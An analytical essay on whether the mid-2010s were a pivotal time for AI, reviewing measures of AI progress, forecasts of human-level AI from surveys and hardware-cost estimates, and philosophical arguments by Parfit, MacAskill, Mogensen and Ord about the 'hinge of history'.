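Some of the difference must be due to timing, since Hanson began asking just before AlexNet. But he and Grace also asked different people. Hanson wanted experts who could look back over twenty years, and they came from many parts of AI. The typical respondent to Grace's survey had worked in the field for six years, so most were comparing about 2013–2016 with about 2010–2013. Many had presumably joined because the field was taking off, and anyone whose speciality had stalled was less likely to be presenting at those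 conferences.

The ImageNet results are a rough check on the respondents' impression. The error rate halved 1.3 times between 2010 and 2013 and twice between 2013 and 2016, so it fell proportionally faster in the second period. But accuracy rose 16.5 percentage points in the first period and only 8.7 in the second. Their impression was therefore right if progress means halving the error rate, but not if it means adding points of accuracy, and they weren't asked which they had in mind.

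The survey is nevertheless the best evidence from the time that progress had sped up, because it covered hundreds of people with direct knowledge. It supports Dean's remark in December 2015 that the advance was speeding up, but it doesn't show that progress was exponential, since progress can accelerate without being exponential.

### The length of tasks AI can do

The measure people now cite most often for exponential AI progress did not exist in 2015. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated AI models by the length of the tasks they could do, measured as the time a skilled person needs. They timed professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in programming and machine learning. The shortest took about a second and the longest many hours.

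For each model they fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. The chance is therefore 50% when t equals h. They called h the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks.

The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over those six years it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Requiring success on 80% of attempts would have made the horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time.

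Growth has since sped up. By early 2026 the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The latest models are hard to rate because they fail too few tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

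This is stronger evidence of exponential growth than anything available in 2015. The series spans a more than 3,000-fold range, and METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It didn't fit an S-curve because the data showed no sign of slowing, so it would have had to guess the ceiling.

However, the rate depends on the tasks chosen. On a separate set of programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days. The horizon itself also depends on whose completion times are used, since outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own staff to fix the same problems. This kind of error matters less for the trend, because if every horizon were ten times too long, the curve would shift by less than two years and keep its slope.

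Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth may come from models improving within that easier range.

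Other evidence still points to a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

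None of this can be extended back to 2015. Extending the 207-day doubling trend back from GPT-2 to the end of that year gives a horizon of about four hundredths of a second, and no software task is that short. The systems of 2015 couldn't read the instructions for these tasks, so they would all score zero. A similar measure for board games would have placed AlphaGo far above GPT-2, since people spend hours on a single game of Go. The time horizon measures an ability that hardly existed before language models, so we can't use its growth since 2019 to infer how fast AI was improving when it consisted of separate systems for separate tasks.

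### Predicting the next word

Another way to measure language models is by how well they predict text, which doesn't require human times or task lists. Models first learn to do this in a stage called pretraining, and researchers can test them on text they haven't seen. The resulting score, called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is low when the model gives a high probability to each word or word fragment that actually comes next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the company's own figures, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models.

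In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. At the earlier rate, perplexity would have taken more than 30 years to halve, while the time horizon was doubling every seven months. Both are measures of language models' progress between 2022 and 2025, and both changed roughly exponentially, but their rates differ by a factor of about 50.

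Part of the gap arises because the loss leaves out later stages of training, including, as Kaplan pointed out, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* interprets the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 as a sign that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

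The sharp break in 2026 also has an ordinary explanation. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the steep fall was delayed progress, and the average over the whole period would better reflect the pace. Mowshowitz mentioned a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted to testing the models on only a small amount of data.

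Unlike the time horizon, perplexity was already in use in 2015. Researchers commonly tested language models on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, where the best single network's perplexity fell 20%, from about 78 in late 2014 to 62 in late 2016. These results can't be joined to OpenAI's series, which uses the company's own program code as its test and models trained on vastly more text. A specialist at the time could have seen steady improvement but couldn't have predicted much from it, since nobody knew which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

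## How near human-level AI seemed in 2015

Exponential growth makes a particular time special only if the growing quantity is about to reach a level that matters. For most people who called the mid-2010s special, that level was human ability, and nobody in 2015 knew how far away it was. Forecasters either calculated a date from the price of computing or asked experts for one, and the dates ranged from already past to several centuries away.

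Both approaches need a definition of human-level AI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later regretted not saying whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. Muehlhauser made the test stricter by requiring the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations in US government statistics, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

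### A date from the price of computing

One way to get a date is to ask when a computer as powerful as the brain will be affordable, as Urban did. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, applied the method to several estimates of the brain's power. By Grace's estimate, a computer performing one operation per second cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate for the brain works out to about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, so matching it would cost

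3 × 10¹³ × $10⁻¹³ = $3 an hour.

Grace compared this cost with the pay of a person who earns $100 an hour. If prices fall tenfold every four years, hardware that costs c dollars an hour in 2015 becomes competitive in the year

2015 + 4 · log₁₀(c/100).

The three largest estimates in the table come from a workshop on copying the brain in software, and they differ in how much biological detail the copy includes.

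| Brain's operations per second | Cost per hour in 2015 | Date, if prices fall tenfold every 4 years | Date, if every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ (Moravec) | $3 | 2009 | Before 2015 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | 2019 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁸ (firing of nerve cells) | $100,000 | 2027 | 2045 |
| 10²² (cells' electrical behaviour) | $1 billion | 2043 | 2085 |
| 10²⁵ (cells' chemistry) | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2115 |

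Grace knew of no slowdown in the fall of prices, but Carey later cited data in which prices had recently taken 10 to 16 years to fall tenfold. The last column uses the faster rate, tenfold every 10 years, which moves the later dates by decades.

Even assuming a single price trend, Grace's dates fell within what she called a "half-century long haze". Including more estimates of the brain's computing power widens that range. AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace wrote, collected estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, the dates based on those estimates span 64 years.

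The predicted date also depends on what price counts as affordable. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected computers costing about $1,000 to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Grace thought somebody would build a human-level AI as soon as the hardware cost $1 million, a thousand times as much, which brings the date forward by twelve years.

It is also unclear what would happen when computers matched the brain. If the brain relies on simple ideas, enough hardware and a little effort might produce human-level AI almost at once. If it relies on methods nobody has discovered, the hardware might be nearly irrelevant. Grace thought the truth probably lay in between, so human-level AI was more likely to arrive around the time computers matched the brain. Since that time is so uncertain, the argument gives no more reason to single out 2015 than 2030.

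Muehlhauser placed very little weight on such calculations, partly because of the uncertainty about the brain and partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain long before, but nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors and found its own energy. Some forecasters added years for the difficulty of software, but every such figure he had seen seemed to be a guess.

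Moravec's predicted dates moved later over time. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he projected in 1978 that hardware equivalent to the brain would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. In 1998 he expected the hardware in the 2020s, and in 2009 he thought it was still 20 or 30 years away.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a more careful version from Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed to train, not just run, a network as powerful as the brain. She also allowed for growing budgets. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that her median date was 2052 when she finished in 2020, and that she moved it to 2040 two years later. One reason was that she had overestimated the price of computing in 2020.

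### What AI researchers expected

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to four groups, 549 people in all, and 170 replied. The respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that no major disaster interrupted science. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
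| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |

Urban told his readers that the median expert expected human-level AI in 2040, the 50% date for all four groups together. But 72 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI), and most of those people were trying to build it. In his corrections to Urban, Muehlhauser recommended 2050, the figure for the most-cited authors.

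That figure depends on only 29 people, and the other 71 may have had different views. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He wrote that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". To check whether people who hadn't replied held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the most-cited authors among them. Two then replied, and both named earlier dates than their group's median, which is slightly reassuring, though two people can't represent the rest.

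Respondents also disagreed more than the medians show. Among the most-cited authors, the mean date for a 50% chance was 2072, 22 years after the median, because some people named very distant years. The figures exclude anyone who answered "never". Across all four groups, 28 people, or 16.5%, said there would never be a 90% chance. Counting them would move the median for that question past 2075, to a year later than about 60% of the dated answers.

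The most-cited authors were older than the average academic and had earned many of their citations before deep learning took off. When Müller and Bostrom asked all four groups which research approaches would contribute most, about 40% chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science. So the dates were not mainly a reaction to AlexNet, and may have reflected older forecasts. Muehlhauser suspected that Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known calculations had influenced many experts. If so, the surveys do not independently confirm the calculations.

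Small changes in a question's wording could move the forecast date by decades. In their mid-2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines could do so for every occupation. These are almost the same question, but Alexander reports median answers of 2061 and 2138. AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives earlier dates for later versions of the survey, 2059 for the 2022 version and 2047 for the 2023 version.

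Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to gauge opinion and "not to get well-founded predictions". Their results are still useful as a record of opinion. The most-cited researchers who replied did not agree that human-level AI was at least a century away. But their median estimate was almost four decades away, and they gave only a 10% chance of it arriving by 2024.

### Individual forecasts

People who published their own dates disagreed even more. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, and Shane Legg of DeepMind expected it in 2028. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, mainly because of trends in hardware. According to AI Impacts, dates in public statements tend to be about a decade earlier than those in surveys, probably in part because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it.

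Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and wrote that many of his colleagues did too. In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had reached that figure in 2012 from experts' estimates of how far their own subfields had come. He trusted those estimates more than their guesses about AI as a whole because people tend to be overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. He also pointed out that researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do almost everything.

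Muehlhauser was 70% confident that high-level machine intelligence would take between 10 and 120 years, and called even this estimate unstable. If he had divided the remaining 30% evenly between shorter and longer times, he would have given a 15% chance to the next ten years. That fits poorly with his remark on the same page that he "confidently" expected no such machine within ten years. He may have put most of the 30% beyond 120 years, or he may have been so uncertain that his two estimates didn't quite agree.

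Some people thought that ignorance itself justified giving human-level AI a 10% chance within ten years. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argues against this and puts the chance at no more than 1 or 2%. Someone who gives 10% to every dramatic event they know little about will soon be nearly certain that one of them is about to happen. With 20 independent events, the chance of at least one is

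1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The objection to using 10% as a default is fair, but it doesn't show that the right figure for AI was as low as 2%, because that depends on evidence about AI.

### What past hype implies

Sceptics often pointed out that AI researchers had been wrong before. Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), checked the original sources and found that some early researchers had been far too optimistic. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994.

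Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

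Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level computing within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42%, correctly, in more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues against promising too much.

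Some early AI researchers thought that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. They were wrong, so people in 2016 should have been cautious about drawing the same conclusion from a single impressive Go program.

Past failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem that the dates people gave in 2015 were too early. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in the main collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interviewer. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the failures people remember are also a biased sample. Suppose that in 1990 equal numbers of people predicted human-level AI in 20, 40 and 60 years. By 2015 only the 20-year predictions would have been proved wrong, so every known failure would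 have been too early, even though one of the other groups might turn out to be right.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions and found that the experts contradicted each other. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The experts still contradicted each other, so many of them must be wrong. This is a reason to consider a wider range of dates, both earlier and later, rather than to expect human-level AI later.

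### The forecasts in December 2026

Two forecasts from 2015 about Go were right. Muehlhauser wrote in May that Go programs did not yet reliably beat humans "but they will soon", and Mallah named 2016. AlphaGo won ten months after Muehlhauser's prediction. In the mid-2016 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2024 for the harder task of beating the best players after training on only about as many games as those players had played. Researchers in the 2022 survey gave a later date, 2032, and Alexander counted the task as still undone in June 2023.

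Muehlhauser also expected that no machine translation system would be as good as a mid-level human translator for at least another ten years, until May 2025. In June 2023 Alexander judged that AI did not yet meet even an easier standard, translating as well as a fluent person who isn't an expert. The forecast therefore held for at least eight of its ten years. Language models improved a great deal in the last two, and whether it still held then probably depends on the language and the kind of text, so it is safer to call the forecast mostly right.

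He had forecast that there would be no high-level machine intelligence within ten years, a period that ended in October 2025. That month, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs launched the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects.

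The best score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes it to Anthropic's Fable 5 and gives 8.3% for the next best model. A typical professional would score about 50%, far above 16.1%, because two equally skilled people would each do the better job about half the time.

The 240 projects in the index are worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each, so Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times the human cost would allow $6 million for an average project. An agent with that budget and six months of training might do much better. But the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, while the 95% of occupations in his definition must include many that require physical work, such as nursing and plumbing.

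Some people in the industry say that human-level AI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. It also reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

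That is good evidence of an ability to learn new tasks, but solving puzzles is not the same as working in most professions. Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that by AGI, Brockman meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Huang's example was an AI that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Both are much narrower than the definitions from 2013 and 2015. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the journalist George Musser writes that the meaning of the term has slipped.

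Under Muehlhauser's definition, high-level machine intelligence had not arrived by October 2025 and still hasn't as of December 2026. But a forecast that was accurate for ten years may not hold for the eleventh or fifteenth. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1%, which Import AI (2026) describes as a significant improvement, took only nine months. METR's time horizons have also been growing quickly, and models newer than Fable 5 are now available.

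### Right and justified

People judging old forecasts tend to think that the outcome was inevitable and that forecasters should have seen it coming. *AI prediction case study 1* calls this tendency, hindsight bias, "very strong and misleading". The outcome shows whether a forecast was correct, but it can't show on its own whether the evidence available at the time justified the forecast.

The 2016 survey shows that forecasts can come true partly by luck. Researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023 and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and that only one had fallen outside the researchers' 90% range. They had even named the right year for the essay. But when Grace repeated the survey in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than the new panel expected and none came later. The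 panel predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019, and that it would write the essay in 2025, although it could do so within months of the survey.

Alexander suggested that researchers often name whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty. If so, a guess of "about seven years" made in 2016 would be right for an event that came in 2023, but much the same guess made in 2022 would be years too late. The two panels didn't fit this pattern exactly. Their median date moved three years later over the six years between surveys, whereas a fixed waiting time would have moved it six years later. Still, the first panel's success is much weaker evidence of knowledge than it seemed before the second survey.

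For Go, a sensible forecasting method would have given a badly wrong answer. In 2015 a careful forecaster could have extended the long-run trend in the ratings of Go programs. AlphaGo was almost 13 years ahead of that trend, so this forecaster would have expected a program of its strength in the late 2020s. Muehlhauser's forecast of "soon" was right, but he gave no reasons for it, and it was hard to get wrong because it had no date.

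He did give reasons for expecting no high-level machine intelligence within ten years. In one, he listed the abilities that AI lacked, such as long-term memory and planning in stages, and considered the shortest time researchers might need to supply them all. He admitted that he had not seen anybody estimate that time with much more than intuition. Such a list can also become outdated quickly. The dependence on labelled data that Dubhashi and Lappin had pointed to lasted only a few more years. His forecast was reasonable, but the evidence didn't justify certainty.

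The outcome does little to separate him from people who held quite different views. Suppose one forecaster gave high-level machine intelligence a 2% chance of arriving by 2025, and another gave it 15%. They would have put the chance of what actually happened at 98% and 85%, so the result favours the first by a ratio of only

0.98 / 0.85 ≈ 1.15.

Someone who found the two equally credible in 2015 should now give the first a 54% chance of being the better forecaster. The same caution applies to later criticism of Open Philanthropy. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses it of having had bad timelines and of having reached them through invalid reasoning. The second charge is separate from the first, and a critic has to examine the reasoning behind the timelines to establish it, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

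## Whether a period can be shown to be pivotal

Calling 2015 pivotal means that actions taken then mattered unusually much, so showing it requires comparing 2015 with other times when people could act. Knowing exactly when human-level AI would arrive would not have been enough to tell whether 2015 was a good time to do something about it. Several philosophers have tried to compare periods in this way, but mostly whole centuries.

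### Parfit's claim

Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011, the year before AlexNet, he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He did not mention trends in AI. His reasons were that science had changed the world faster in the previous two centuries than ever before, and that people would soon have far more power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their descendants. He thought that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

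In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit said that the present might be the most critical part of the universe's history. He argued that humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, and that if so, only they could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. One of the dangers he mentioned was a large asteroid, which could end human life only while everyone lives on the same planet.

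Parfit's hinge lasts several centuries, so accepting his view gives no reason to consider 2015 more pivotal than 1985 or 2115. According to the EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, Ord and Karnofsky later endorsed the hypothesis. Karnofsky's 2021 version also concerned a long period, a whole century.

### MacAskill's measure of influence

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, questioned the claim in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He developed his argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020, revised 2022). He noted that Parfit had made the claim in print without arguing for it.

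MacAskill defined the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. Expected good is the average amount of good across possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He chose this definition to help people who care about the very long-run future decide whether to spend money now or save it. At 5% a year after inflation, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

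MacAskill's definition of influence counts what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have kept him out of politics, had great influence even if they did nothing. Influence also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer whose choices could have shaped the whole human future, but who had no way of knowing this, had little influence. Similarly, 2015 could have been a decisive year for AI without being an influential one, if nobody yet knew what to do.

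MacAskill considered two ways the present could be exceptionally influential. One is that the risk of extinction is unusually high. On this view, which he named the "Time of Perils" after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity gained the power to destroy itself with nuclear weapons and may soon be able to do so with engineered germs, but the danger will pass when people become wiser or settle on other planets. The argument depends on the danger passing, because if the risk of extinction were 10% in every century forever, humanity could expect to last only about ten centuries, and surviving one of them would not secure a long future. For the present to be influential, people must also be able to reduce the risk.

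A period could also be pivotal if some technology would soon let whoever is in control fix their values permanently. MacAskill associates this view with Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the technology to be superintelligent AI. They thought an intelligence explosion could make one machine more intelligent than all of humanity within days or weeks, and its goals would then determine the future. The decisive moment would therefore be the arrival of superintelligence, not 2015. But MacAskill allowed that earlier periods could still be very influential if people used them to shape the values of those alive when superintelligence arrived.

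### The base-rate argument

In his first argument against the claim, MacAskill says that before looking at any evidence, we should each treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, a principle called the self-sampling assumption. The chance of being among the m most influential people out of n is then m/n. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, he estimates that a trillion trillion people are still to come, and the chance falls to one in a billion billion.

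Evidence can overcome a tiny starting probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, probably nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time is suspicious in the same way, because it could easily come from people overestimating the importance of what is happening around them. The Chinese philosopher Li Si, for example, told the ruler of Qin more than two thousand years ago that his chance to unite the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

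Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on a probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the fraction is called the Bayes factor. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In his 2019 post, MacAskill assumed that people at the hinge of history would certainly see evidence of it. He also supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had equally strong-looking evidence and been wrong. That makes the Bayes factor 1/0.01, or 100, which raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He put his final estimate between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt "very made-up".

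The Bayes factor depends on how often people wrongly think their own time is pivotal. MacAskill listed the rise of several religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars as times when people could reasonably have thought this. If five of the past hundred centuries were false alarms, the factor is only 20. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are a kind of evidence that no earlier century had would choose a factor above 100. However, a hundred centuries of history can't show that false alarms are as rare as one in 10,000 centuries.

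### A century, a decade and a year

If humanity lasts another million years, and each of those 10,000 centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the odds for this century are 1 to 9,999. We would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 9,999 to reach even odds. With MacAskill's factor of 100, the probability would be only about 1%.

A decade needs about ten times as much evidence as a century, and a year about a hundred times as much:

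| Period compared | Factor needed for this century | For this decade | For this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1,000 years | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Next million years | 9,999 | 99,999 | 999,999 |
| Next 10 million years | 99,999 | 999,999 | 9,999,999 |

The first row is the most useful for a donor, who can hardly expect to pass money on for more than about a thousand years. It is much easier to believe that a century is pivotal when comparing only those ten centuries. MacAskill replied that most of the evidence for this narrower claim would apply equally well to any of the next few centuries. For instance, people will probably still live on one planet in 2150, so living on one planet doesn't make this century more likely to be pivotal than the next.

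The same problem arises within a century. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance that the twenty-first century is the most influential, and assume that the most influential decade and year fall within the most influential century. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between decades or years, each decade of the century has a 5% chance and each year has a 0.5% chance. Reaching even odds would take further evidence with a Bayes factor of 19 for the 2010s, or 199 for 2015 alone.

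Most arguments for a pivotal century can't provide that further evidence. Nuclear weapons existed throughout the period, and the growing human power over nature that Parfit described spans all of it. Showing that 2015 was pivotal requires a fact that distinguishes the mid-2010s from the decades before and after.

### Mogensen on the random draw

Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, objected in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill had changed Parfit's claim. In MacAskill's version, we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people, which can be true only if humanity survives. Anyone who knew it was true could therefore stop worrying about extinction. But Parfit meant that humanity's survival was in doubt and that people needed to act.

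Mogensen corrected this by treating the length of the future as uncertain, and this greatly changes the starting probability. Let N be the number of centuries left, counting this one. A random draw gives this century a chance of 1/N for each possible value of N, so the overall chance is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain. One divided by the average is about 1 in 900,000. But the average of 1/N is

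0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 10%.

Mogensen's mathematics is right, so the base-rate argument can't persuade someone who already thinks extinction is fairly likely. But nearly all of the 10% chance that this century is the most influential one left comes from the possibility that it is the only one left. This doesn't show that anybody could prevent extinction. The 10% extinction risk is also an assumption that needs its own evidence.

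In a 2020 note added to his post, MacAskill explained that he was asking whether this century is both the most influential and followed by an enormous future. That combination is still very unlikely if this century is treated as a random draw. So Mogensen's objection works against the argument as an answer to Parfit, but it doesn't itself support Parfit's claim.

### The case for early periods

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Ord rejected the assumption of a random draw because some decisive events, such as extinction or the permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. If such an event has the same chance of happening each century until it occurs, it is more likely to happen in an early century than a late one, because it can happen in a late century only if all the earlier ones passed without it.

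Nobody knows how likely the event is in each century, so Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past experience. If n centuries have passed without the event, the chance of it in the next is

1 / (n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a starting probability of about 1 in 2,000 of being pivotal. Ord preferred a variant of the rule that halves this. He also preferred counting people to counting centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which makes the starting probability 5%, or 2.5% with his variant.

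The result depends heavily on which of these starting probabilities is used. With the same evidence, a Bayes factor of 100 from MacAskill, the 1 in 100,000 that MacAskill starts from becomes 0.1%, Ord's 1 in 2,000 becomes about 5%, and Ord's 1 in 20 becomes 84%.

MacAskill replied that the result of Ord's rule depends heavily on when we start counting. Starting with the first cities, about 50 centuries ago, gives a chance of 1 in 52, while starting with the industrial revolution gives 1 in 4 or 5. The rule also gives strange answers to similar questions. The first person who ever lived would have had to put their chance of being the strongest person in history at 50%, even if they knew billions more would follow. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an event rules out later ones or where the size of the future population is radically unknown.

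Ord also conceded that Laplace's rule gave only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event, so it would have led us to expect that the event had already happened. But another commenter pointed out that the random draw also fits history poorly when applied to other events, because it would have made it very unlikely that life would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years.

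Ord's more modest point is that earlier periods deserve a higher starting probability of being pivotal than later ones. This doesn't depend on his exact numbers, and MacAskill was sympathetic to it. It shows that base rates alone can't rule out a pivotal century, but it gives little reason to single out 2015, because 2005 was earlier still. Even if this century has a 5% chance of being pivotal, an average decade within it has only a 0.5% chance.

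### Whether later people have more influence

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a starting probability, is that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they know more. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms, and could not have known how long humanity might last or how to help it survive. MacAskill would rather that person had passed money on to us than spent it on their own idea of a better future. People in 1970 knew much more, but they had not heard of nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the whole planet. Since knowledge is still growing, he expects people in the future to be more influential than we are.

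By this reasoning, someone trying to make AI safe was better placed in 2015 than in 1990, but worse placed than in 2025. MacAskill mentions that researchers learned only in the 2010s how well deep learning worked, which showed them what much of the safety research should look like.

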